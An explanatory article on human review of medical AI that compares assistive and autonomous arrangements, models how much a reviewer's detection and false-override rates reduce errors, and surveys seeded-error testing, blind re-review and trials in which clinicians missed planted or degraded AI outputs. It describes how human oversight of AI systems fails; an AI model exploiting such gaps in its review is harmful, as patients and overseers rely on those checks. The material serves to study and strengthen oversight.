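# Human review of medical AI when the AI does the work

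## What is the difference between AI that assists a clinician and AI that does the work?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes on parts of the work of doctors, nurses and other clinicians. Some of it reads scans or estimates a patient's risk of a disease. Much of the newer software uses large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text, like the models behind chatbots. Hospitals use LLMs as ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Other systems interview patients or propose treatment. In a 2024 American Medical Association (AMA) survey cited by the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2026), two in three American doctors reported using AI for tasks such as charting or planning care.

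All of this software makes mistakes. The usual safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who must see or approve the output before it takes effect. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave Michigan Law the example of an AI that looks at a photograph of a skin lesion and tells the patient it is precancerous. There is a human in the loop only if a dermatologist confirms the finding before the patient is told.

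The phrase leaves open how well the person checks, which has become more important as the clinician's job has changed. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift "from decision-maker to AI reviewer", in which clinicians accept, reject or revise the software's output and are the last check before it reaches the patient.

### One renewal, four arrangements

Prescription renewal is a good place to see the change, because the task is routine and because a pilot in Utah has put AI to work on it. Suppose a woman of 64 takes lisinopril for high blood pressure and asks for another three months' supply. Lisinopril can raise the level of potassium in the blood, and some other drugs push it higher still, at worst far enough to disturb the heart's rhythm. Three weeks ago a heart clinic at another hospital started her on one of those drugs, spironolactone. Her own doctor's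 record does not list it yet. (The patient is invented; the interaction is real.)

When AI assists, a doctor may handle a prescription renewal herself. She phones the patient, learns about a new pill the patient is taking, looks up the last blood test and waits for a new potassium result before deciding. The AI then comments on her decision and may warn her about the dose. If the comment is useless, little is lost, because she has done the whole job herself.

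The AI's suggestion can also come first. The doctor opens the request and sees "renew, 90 days" on the screen. She still calls the patient and opens the test results before she agrees or disagrees. The suggestion may sway her, but she has facts that did not come from the AI, such as the spironolactone, which comes up on the call.

If a chatbot does the work instead, it interviews the patient, pulls her record, applies the clinic's rules and writes the renewal. The woman mentions "a water pill from the heart people", but the AI leaves it out of its summary. The doctor receives a paragraph that recommends renewal because her blood pressure is controlled, her potassium was normal in the spring and she has no new medicines. The doctor reads it, sees nothing odd and approves the renewal.

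The clinic could also remove the button. The AI would then send the renewal straight to the pharmacy, and a month later a doctor would check one renewal in twenty against the interview and the full record. If this case is in the sample, she may find the missing drug. That could be too late to help this patient, but the clinic could still have the software fixed for later patients.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the facts | What the clinician does before the drug goes out | Check against evidence from outside the AI |
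|---|---|---|---|
| AI comments | Clinician | Makes the decision | Yes |
| AI suggests | Clinician, after seeing the suggestion | Examines the evidence, then decides | Yes |
| AI decides, clinician approves | AI | Reads the AI's account and approves it | None, unless the clinician goes looking |
| AI acts alone | AI | Nothing | Afterwards, in a sample |

### Verification and approval

The usual vocabulary puts the doctor who phoned the patient and the doctor who pressed the button in the same category. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines human-in-the-loop deployment as one where a human reviews the AI's outputs and determines whether and how to use them, which both doctors did. It uses "human on the loop" for an AI that acts first while staff review its actions later. The usual distinction is therefore whether review happens before an output takes effect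 (prospective) or afterwards (retrospective). For the woman on lisinopril, it mattered more whether her doctor had any source of facts besides the AI.

Verification means comparing an AI output with evidence that does not come from the AI, such as the patient, the image, the recording or the record. Approval means letting the output through. A clinician can approve with or without verifying, and the signature looks the same either way. Rubber-stamping is approval without verification, so the approval does not depend on whether the output is right. The word suggests laziness, which is a little unfair, because the doctor in the example could have spent ten minutes on that paragraph and still missed the spironolactone. Close reading will catch a summary that contradicts itself or a dose ten times too high, but it can't recover a sentence that the summary left out.

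Price's dermatologist is better placed to check the AI's output, provided she looks at the photograph. If she sees only a line of text reading "irregular border, probably precancerous", there is still a human in the loop, but she has nothing to check the text against.

Sometimes the independent evidence is the clinician's own memory. A doctor who reviews an ambient scribe's note was in the room and can compare the draft with what she remembers. AHRQ warns that people remember less of what they read than of what they write, so the scribe may weaken that memory. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's interview has no memory of the conversation, so she needs a transcript, a recording or a call to the patient to verify it, even though the two products can look alike on screen.

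Software can also be unable to record some of the relevant evidence. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss AI Clinician, an experimental system that uses 48 features of the electronic record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Patients also lose fluid in ways that no device logs, so the system could recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A reviewer who reads only the recommendation and the 48 features lacks the same information as the software.

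The AMA, which maintains the codes American doctors use to bill for their services, classifies AI by what the machine contributes. Under the 2025 wording of its *Appendix S*, an "augmentative" tool produces meaningful output that a physician must still interpret and report on, while an "autonomous" one interprets the data and reaches clinical conclusions without a physician's involvement at the time. The AMA's *3 key terms that will forge the future of health care AI* subdivides the autonomous category, and the first subdivision covers AI that offers options a physician must then put into effect. The chatbot's renewal would therefore probably count as autonomous even though a doctor pressed the button. According to the AMA's *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice*, the panel in charge of the codes has since revised the taxonomy, effective January 1, 2027, to sharpen the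 line between its assistive and augmentative categories. Outside billing, autonomous AI more often means a system whose output takes effect without a person approving each case, which describes only the audit arrangement.

### The pull towards approval

A doctor who can open the transcript with one click could check the AI's work against it before approving, but automation bias is one reason to expect that she often won't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants. Price says that people defer to a machine once it has given pretty good answers for a while. AHRQ distinguishes this from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It also notes the irony that hospitals bring in AI to reduce clinicians' workload, and clinicians may get that relief by reviewing less carefully.

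Habli and colleagues describe the economic problem as a dilemma in which clinicians either take the time to form their own opinion, so the AI adds little value, or accept its advice blindly. This is too stark, because checking an answer often takes less time than producing one. It takes seconds, for example, to open a potassium result and see that it is eight months old. The dilemma does apply when checking takes about as long as doing the work, as it does with patient interviews. To find out whether a chatbot left something out, the doctor has to read the whole exchange or ask the patient again. The more of the fact-gathering the AI has done, the less time a clinic can save without giving up the check.

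### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen proposed a test that requires more than a person's presence. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, human judgment protects patients only if the reviewer knows the system, has enough time to examine its output, has the authority to contest its advice, and can step in in practice. A review that meets these conditions is substantive, meaning that the reviewer could find an error and stop it.

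The first problem for the doctor with the button may be that she doesn't know enough. She would need to know that the chatbot's summaries sometimes leave out what patients mention in passing, and how old a blood test can be before the software stops treating it as current. Even then, she could understand the system and still know nothing about the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* states that oversight is meaningful only if the clinician can also inspect the underlying clinical information.

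A doctor who has an hour to review sixty prescription renewals has one minute for each, which is enough to read a paragraph but not to call anyone. If her clinic already plans to use the time the AI saves to see more patients, she can't choose to spend that time on longer reviews.

A licensed doctor can reject an AI's work, but rejecting it can be harder than approving it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist whose own ultrasound examination points to a harmless thyroid cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. To override the tool, the endocrinologist must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify forgoing a biopsy, and faces liability if the tool turns out to be right. When the AI does the work, a doctor who rejects its conclusion would have to take on the same burden with only a summary to go on, without having examined the patient.

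A doctor's ability to intervene depends partly on how the software is set up, such as whether "reject" stops the prescription before the pharmacy fills it, and whether she can order a potassium test from the same screen or must start a new task in another program. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, also distinguish authority over one output from authority over the system. A doctor who catches the missing spironolactone can correct one renewal, but the chatbot will keep leaving out water pills unless someone has a duty to act on her report.

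Atiku and colleagues also argue that review should be assessed for a particular reviewer and a particular checking task. One serious shortfall can defeat the review, and the same doctor may be well equipped for one task and badly equipped for another. This seems right, and it explains why nobody can grade "clinician review" in general. But it remains a theory, because they drew on 64 public Reddit threads, only a handful of them about AI documentation, and observed no AI system in use. The four conditions also come from a commentary. They are a sensible list of what a reviewer needs, but they come with no estimate of how many errors a reviewer who meets all four will catch.

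They also don't rule out that approval can be safe. The doctor can do what the doctor with the telephone did if she has the transcript with the passage about medicines marked, the dated blood results, five minutes and a working "reject" button. She may do it on Monday morning but not on Friday afternoon, even if the software hasn't changed.

### The dispute over the safeguard

Leading medical journals now often publish doubts about clinician review as a safety measure. In a JAMA commentary, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) warned against relying on people to stay alert without help to keep AI safe, and suggested ways to design systems so that vigilance works better. Toro-Tobon and colleagues went further in The BMJ in May 2026, calling clinician review a flawed solution that moves responsibility for safety from developers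 to doctors.

In June, The Lancet followed with a viewpoint by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), *Who's really in the loop?*, which argues that human review works "more as symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. The first, which the renewal illustrates, is that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from questioning the output. The second is that AI can spread existing inequities on a scale that no single doctor could. The third is that oversight built around one neutral reviewer misses harms to people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once. Longer review times would not solve the last two problems, because a doctor who sees one case at a time cannot see a pattern across thousands. Their remedies therefore extend beyond the clinic to community bodies with the power to suspend a harmful system and liability for the institutions that build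 and deploy it.

The AMA is the most prominent defender of the opposing view, that a clinician's judgment is still the best protection patients have. In June 2026 its members adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in the AMA's announcement that AI "cannot replace physician judgment".

Two months later, Whyte told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

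The two sides agree more than they seem to. The AMA asks for "meaningful" physician oversight, for reviewers with appropriate expertise when insurers use AI, and for regular audits of insurers' AI review tools, and its critics could accept all of these. The AMA is defending physicians' judgment, but physicians need the relevant facts to exercise it. The woman's doctor knows that spironolactone and lisinopril can be dangerous together, but she approved the renewal because nobody told her about the spironolactone. The AMA's announcement supports involving doctors, but it doesn't show that an approval step is a good way to involve them, because it gives no figure for how many AI errors physicians catch.

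Price raises a different difficulty: there may be no expert available to do the review. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's work but needs an ophthalmologist to check every answer, it is no use to a town without one. Some doctors now reject the premise that review helps. Axios reports that an August 2026 opinion piece in JAMA, co-written by the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel, argues that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at many cognitive tasks and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse.

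Robert Wachter, one of the three authors who questioned vigilance in 2024, expects AI to take over the day-to-day management of cholesterol, diabetes and blood pressure, perhaps with a doctor on hand for complex cases. He told Tradeoffs that without a doctor's signature, "we don't really know how to bill", and nobody knows whom to sue. Neither reason for the signature has much to do with catching errors. Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) includes a question he passed on from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who asks whether it is fair for the doctor to be the one sued when an AI she has learned to trust gets something wrong after being right twenty times in a row.

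## How much safety can a review step add, and how can it be measured?

If an AI is wrong about 5% of the time, a reviewer lowers that error rate when she catches a wrong output and raises it when she changes or rejects a right one (a false override).

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the reviewer's detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that she catches) and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. The errors she misses then make up e(1 − d) of all cases, and the right answers she spoils make up (1 − e)f. Together they give the residual error, the share of cases still wrong after review:

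residual error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

This assumes that she puts right every error she catches.

In an invented example, an AI handles 1,000 prescription renewals and gets 50 wrong (e = 5%) and 950 right. The reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of the right ones, or 19. If she catches 60% of the errors, she stops 30 and misses 20, so 39 renewals end up wrong. That is 11 fewer than with the AI alone, a smaller gain than the 60% catch rate suggests. If she catches only 30%, she misses 35, and 54 renewals end up wrong, 4 more than with the AI alone.

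Review reduces the number of errors only when the reviewer catches more than she creates, so ed must be greater than (1 − e)f. Dividing both sides by e gives the break-even detection rate, d = f(1 − e)/e. Here that is 0.02 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 38%.

Review helps less as the AI gets more accurate. At e = 1%, the AI gets 10 renewals wrong and 990 right, and the same reviewer makes about 20 of the right ones wrong. Even if she caught all ten of the AI's errors, the total number of errors would double. The reviewer who catches 60% of errors adds more than she removes once the AI's error rate falls below f/(d + f), about 3.2%.

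The invented figures are close to some real ones. Caruba, Boussadi and colleagues (2015), in *A simulation study of the interception of prescribing errors by clinical pharmacists*, gave five pharmacists in one hospital department the same 100 prescriptions. A committee of five other pharmacists found errors in 5.6% of the 908 order lines. The five being tested each caught between 19.6% and 56.9% of these errors and wrongly flagged between 1.3% and 7.2% of the correct lines. If every flag led to a change, a pharmacist with the best score on both counts would cut the errors from 56 per 1,000 lines to about 36, and one with the worst scores would double them to about 113. But a flag often leads to a phone call, and the prescriber can explain why the order was right.

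Plans for human review sometimes omit these numbers. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which offers a method for choosing which outputs to send to a person, explicitly assumes that reviewers never err (d = 100%, f = 0).

### When some errors matter more

So far every error has counted equally, whether it was a misspelled street name or a missed drug interaction. Suppose the average error the reviewer catches would have done harm M, and the average false override does harm m. Review then reduces harm when edM is greater than (1 − e)fm. With the AI at 1% errors, the reviewer who catches 60% stops six errors per 1,000 renewals and wrongly overrides about 20 correct answers. She adds more errors than she stops, but she still reduces harm if the errors she stops are, on average, more than 3.3 times as harmful as her false overrides.

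That is plausible for renewals. A false override may only mean that the patient waits a day for a phone call, while a missed drug interaction can put her in hospital. But a false override can also cause harm if it leaves a patient without blood pressure tablets.

It also matters which errors the reviewer catches. If five of the 50 errors are dangerous, she could reach a 60% detection rate by catching 29 of the 45 harmless ones and only one of the dangerous ones. A clinic that reports only the overall rate would not notice that she missed four of the five dangerous errors.

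Review also takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding when review is worthwhile, which also applies to medicine. If an output is right with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c and the chance of an error after review is r, then review has the lower expected cost only when q < 1 − r − c/L. In the invented clinic, q is 0.95 and r is 0.039, so a review must cost less than 1.1% of what an average error costs. At five minutes a renewal, the clinic spends 5,000 minutes to end up with 11 fewer errors, or about seven and a half hours for each. Spending that long is worthwhile to prevent a hospital admission but not to correct a street name.

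### Why the detection rate changes

The detection rate depends partly on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. The chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. If κ is five minutes, as in the paper's example, a reviewer needs about 4.6 minutes per item to catch 60% of errors. Half that time catches 37%, just below the break-even rate in the invented clinic. The curve is an assumption, and it is generous for errors that are omissions from the AI's summary.

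In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the AI's true error rate and weighs her time against the harm from a missed error checks less as the AI improves. The work gets faster, but the share of cases in which an error gets past her stays the same until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth her time.

A reviewer who overestimates the AI does worse. Lijo tested this by having AI reviewers check briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This shows how a mistaken belief about e can lower d, though it isn't evidence about doctors.

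The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 people without training in face comparison to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some pairs showed different people whom commercial face recognition software had scored as very alike. The volunteers accepted under 10% of the false matches that would pass only a lenient security setting, but over 20% of those that would also pass a much stricter one. The researchers didn't tell them the software's decisions, so deference to the machine can't explain the difference. The volunteers also rejected a third of the true matches, although the researchers had picked difficult ones and counted "not sure" as a rejection.

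Medical AI may not behave like face recognition. But if better software removes the easy errors first, e and d will both fall, so a clinic can't assume that the detection rate it measured on last year's version still holds.

### Why agreement rates prove little

A clinic can easily count how often its reviewers agree with the AI. In the invented clinic, with the AI wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, five different reviewers would produce these results:

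| Reviewer | Cases overridden | Agreement with the AI | Cases wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 50 |
| Catches 30% of errors, overrides 2% of correct outputs | 34 | 96.6% | 54 |
| Catches 60% of errors, overrides 2% of correct outputs | 49 | 95.1% | 39 |
| Overrides 49 cases at random | 49 | 95.1% | about 94 |
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 95.0% | 0 |

Agreement with the AI is highest for the reviewer who approves everything and lowest for the one who makes no mistakes. A reviewer who overrides 49 cases at random agrees with the AI as often as the one who catches 60% of its errors, but she would catch only two or three errors and overturn about 47 correct answers.

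The agreement rate depends on the reviewer as well as on the software. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* compares two groups of about 39,800 prescriptions, all already approved by software, at a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs. Pharmacists rejected 0.24% in the control group and 1% in the group with a new, pharmacist-centred way of working. Unless the control prescriptions really had about a quarter as many problems, pharmacists in that group probably missed most of the problems they would have caught under the new way of working. The control group's 99.76% agreement rate could therefore make the software look better than it was.

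Agreement between a clinician and an AI is stronger evidence that their answer is right if the clinician decides before she sees the AI's answer, because she can't simply copy it. Agreement figures, including those from Utah's prescription pilot, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who decided first. Even when the clinician decides first, she and the AI can make the same mistake, especially if both work from the same incomplete record.

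Changes in agreement can still be a useful warning. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, proposes that hospitals monitor disagreement between clinicians and AI. If a doctor who used to override one renewal in twenty now overrides none, the software may have improved or she may have stopped checking. Her manager would have to review some of her cases to find out which.

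### What 250 clean cases establish

Suppose a clinic checks 250 AI renewals and finds no errors. If the AI's true error rate is p, the chance of 250 correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)²⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.2%. The clinic can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than about 1.2%, but not that it is zero.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for the same calculation. After n operations without a complication, the upper limit on the complication rate is 3/n. An error rate of 1.2% would mean 1,200 wrong renewals in every 100,000. The clinic would need about 3,000 cases without an error to lower the limit to 0.1%.

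The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the 250 in the sample. A clinic that starts with healthy patients who take one drug learns little about frail patients who take nine. A software update can also make the old sample irrelevant.

The upper limit on the error rate also depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches. If she finds no errors in 250 cases, the limit is about 2% if she catches 60% of errors and about 4% if she catches 30%. If she approves everything, the 250 cases don't set a limit.

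### Seeded errors

Measuring a detection rate requires knowing where the errors are. One way to do this is to seed errors, which means placing known mistakes among the items under review, under safe conditions. The share of seeded errors that reviewers catch is an estimate of the detection rate, d.

Airports have long done this with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report something suspicious, the software immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Airports typically add fictional threats to between 1% and 4% of bags. Besides measuring detection, this gives screeners practice at finding threats they would otherwise hardly ever see, which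 matters because people are worse at spotting rare targets.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more fictional threats also did better in the covert tests. Overall, though, screeners caught a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items (79%). Seeds can therefore show who is better at the task, or whether a team is getting worse, but the score probably overstates the share of real threats people catch.

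Artificial-looking seeds could be one reason. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six projected images had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. But the effect was small. They estimated that the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7% to 12.8% without misaligned threats.

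The data can also show when people start to miss more. CASRA (2018), an airport security research centre, describes a study in which the detection rate had dropped by 2% after ten minutes of heavy workload and then fell faster as the shift went on.

About 55% of hospital pharmacies in the Netherlands already use a form of seeding that puts no real patient at risk. Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel (2024) describe the system in *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance*. Every three months, the organisers email the pharmacies two invented patients, each with a medical history, laboratory results and a medication list that contains deliberate errors. The pharmacies have a month to report the errors they find. Because the staff know it is a test, it measures their ability to find errors rather than their performance during busy routine work.

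Simulated rooms have the same limitation, though the results can still be sobering. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a 2025 study of drug administration with planted hazards, only 55% of participants noticed a documented allergy. The median participant completed one of the seven double-check steps.

To test everyday review of AI outputs, a clinic would have to plant test cases in the ordinary queue. For the renewal chatbot, it could invent a patient who mentions a water pill in the interview and leave the pill out of the AI's summary. A reviewer could catch the omission only by opening the transcript. The clinic would have to make sure that the prescription can't reach a pharmacy, tell the reviewer right after she decides that the case was a test, and keep the invented patient out of real records. A technical fault in these safeguards could hurt someone. Reviewing even a harmless test case takes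 a few minutes that a real patient might have needed.

A clinic also needs enough seeds to measure detection reliably. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per screener gave the minimum reliability for comparing groups, as long as the images were hard enough. The higher reliability they recommend for decisions about individuals took 214, averaged over the four years. At that airport's rate of 2.9%, a doctor who reviews sixty renewals a day would see fewer than two seeds a day and need almost three months to reach 100. A clinic that only wants to measure its whole team can pool the results. If the team catches 60 of 100 seeds, its detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%, which is above the break-even rate in the invented clinic.

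But planting errors to test reviewers may also make them more alert. If the real error rate is one in 1,000 and the clinic plants errors in three of every 100 cases, reviewers will see thirty planted errors for every real one. That would be good for patients, but the clinic can't assume reviewers would be as alert without the planted errors.

Planted errors also depend on which mistakes the people planting them think of. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, a 2026 study that planted 127 errors in radiology reports, acknowledges that these errors could not capture the full variety of real ones. When the researchers examined 800 consecutive real reports, the most common error was an omission.

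Seeding errors alone also does not measure false overrides. To measure those, the clinic must include cases in which it knows the AI is correct and count how often reviewers reject the AI's answer.

Seeding errors also carries a risk for staff. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and a hospital might be tempted to do the same to doctors after only a few seeded errors. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, lists a similar test, mystery shopping, as an option in its *Human review* guidance. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, argues that companies should seed errors and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. The suggestion is sensible, but it comes from a business adviser's short essay, not a trial.

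### Blind re-review

Planted errors can't show whether reviewers miss the kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. To find those, a clinic has to re-examine real cases. In a blind re-review, a second clinician takes a sample of cases and decides each one from the source evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The sample must include approved cases, because those contain the errors that the first reviewer missed.

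In the invented clinic, the reviewer who catches 60% of errors overrides 49 cases and approves 951. A second clinician re-examines all 49 overrides and finds that 30 were justified. She then re-examines 200 randomly chosen approved cases and finds four errors, which suggests about 19 among all 951. The reviewer therefore caught an estimated 30 of about 49 errors, or 61%. Because this estimate depends on only four missed errors, the true detection rate could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. After 249 re-reviews, most of them of approved cases that were fine, the clinic can barely tell whether the reviewer is helping.

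*Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management* (2026), a trial protocol, describes planned checks on a chatbot for patients who have had a procedure to open a blocked heart artery. Two clinical experts will independently grade a random 20% of its answers every week, and a third will settle disagreements. The answers are chosen at random rather than in response to complaints, but this isn't blind re-review because the experts see what the chatbot said.

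The second clinician can be wrong too. In the study by Caruba and colleagues, the pharmacists' agreement with the committee ranged from 0.20 to 0.39, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single pharmacist would have been a poor judge of another's work, and a panel, though better, costs more.

She also needs the right evidence, because if she decides the lisinopril renewal from the AI's summary, she will miss the spironolactone as the first doctor did. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a 2026 review, recommends periodic audits of AI outputs against the source records and fixed conditions for suspending a system. In the evidence it examined, the review found no evaluation of whether its recommended measures reduce harm from AI. For the renewal chatbot, the source records would have to include the recorded interview and, ideally,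 the other hospital's medication list.

Re-review also comes late. If the second clinician finds the missing drug, the patient may already have been taking both drugs for a month, and someone has to phone her that day. A clinic that treats re-review as a research project may forget to arrange the call.

### First answers and review times

Blind re-review can show that a doctor approved a wrong renewal, but not whether the AI misled her or she would have made the same mistake alone. Recording her initial judgment before she sees the AI's answer, the AI's recommendation, and her final decision can help show which happened. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording all three, along with time and workload, and looking for changes from a correct decision to an incorrect one.

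Suppose a doctor first decides to wait for a potassium test before renewing a prescription, but approves the renewal after the AI recommends it. If the test was necessary, the AI's recommendation led her to abandon a correct decision. If the test was necessary but she had planned to renew from the start, the AI didn't cause the mistake, but her review didn't prevent it either. To distinguish these cases from those in which the AI rightly changed her mind, the clinic needs to know which decision was correct in at least a sample of cases. Without that information, the log shows only how often she changed her mind.

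Giving a first answer adds to the doctor's work. She can record her own reading of a scan in a minute, but giving a first answer after a chatbot's interview could use up the time the AI was supposed to save. To limit the work, a clinic might ask for first answers in only one renewal out of twenty. It would have to choose the cases at random, and doctors might still take more care over them than over the rest.

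Reasons for overrides are easier to collect. The ICO expects organisations to log when and why a reviewer overrides an AI decision. The log contains only the errors that somebody caught, but it can reveal repeated faults. If six doctors write "summary left out a medicine" in the same week, the clinic has found a fault that each of them might have taken for a one-off. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect such patterns.

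The software can also record how long each review takes and whether the doctor opened the transcript. If an interview takes three minutes to read and the doctor approves the renewal after eight seconds, she didn't read it. A long review is weaker evidence that she did, since she may have answered the phone with the renewal open. And if the clinic sets a minimum time, some doctors will wait it out before approving. Review times are more useful for choosing cases to re-examine, starting with very fast approvals for patients who take many drugs.

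## Do clinicians notice when the AI is wrong?

Clinicians often don't notice when the AI is wrong. In experiments where the researchers knew which AI outputs were wrong, clinicians corrected roughly a sixth to three fifths of the errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the researchers had made up but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded 80% to 82% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones graded 20% correctly,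 the moderately experienced 25% and the very experienced 45.5%.

### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Later experiments have tested LLMs, which give reasons as well as answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, studied 44 doctors. All had taken 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output critically, so they had more reason than most doctors to be careful.

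The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. The doctors could use or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and they could also consult their usual reference sources. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

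The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes the scoring. For each vignette, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which recommendations the doctor had received. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones.

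The group averages differ by 11.6 points, but the trial reports an effect of 14.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the groups. With only 22 doctors in each group, one could be slightly stronger by chance. If the doctors who got the flawed recommendations were a little more experienced, for example, they would have scored higher than the others on identical advice, which would hide part of the harm. Since the adjustment widened the gap, the group with the flawed set probably did have a small advantage. The choice between the two figures matters little, because 11.6 lies well inside the confidence interval.

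Both figures understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they average over all six vignettes, and in three of those the two groups saw equally sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap on the other three would be about 23 points. Scores also varied more in the group with the flawed set (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), which fits doctors doing well on some vignettes and badly on others.

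The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how often the doctors resisted wrong advice. They got the most likely diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the set that was half flawed. If they were also right in 90.5% of cases in the sound half of that set, they were probably right in about 62% of cases in the flawed half. Not all of those correct diagnoses came from catching the AI's error. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and a doctor who never opens a recommendation can't be misled by it. Among doctors who did read the wrong advice, the share who got the diagnosis right was probably below 62%.

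Every participant in the trial had AI training, so it can't show whether training reduces automation bias. Untrained doctors might have done worse. The physician Sam Ashoo nevertheless takes the trial as evidence that training made no difference (*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, 2026). The trial does show that 20 hours of training left plenty of room for error. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a nudge as a further remedy.

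### An AI that stopped working

Software can also get worse while a hospital is using it, for example after a faulty update. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. In this randomised study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then to 50% and finally to 0%.

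According to Neely, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% at the start to about 58% at the end. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5%) said so.

Human judgment made the results worse while the AI worked well and much better once it had failed. At the start, the AI alone would have been wrong in 10% of cases, but the physicians who used it were wrong in about 19%, so they must have rejected many correct answers. At the end, the AI alone would have been wrong every time, but the physicians were still right in more than half of the cases.

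Oddly, physicians often contradicted the AI but did not report that it had broken down. Catching a wrong answer and recognising a faulty system seem to be separate skills. A doctor may blame each disagreement on a difficult recording and move on to the next. If nobody reports the fault, the software stays in use and the remaining 42% of errors continue.

In the last block alone, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues, so some of the fall in accuracy could have come from confusing evidence rather than the AI's advice.

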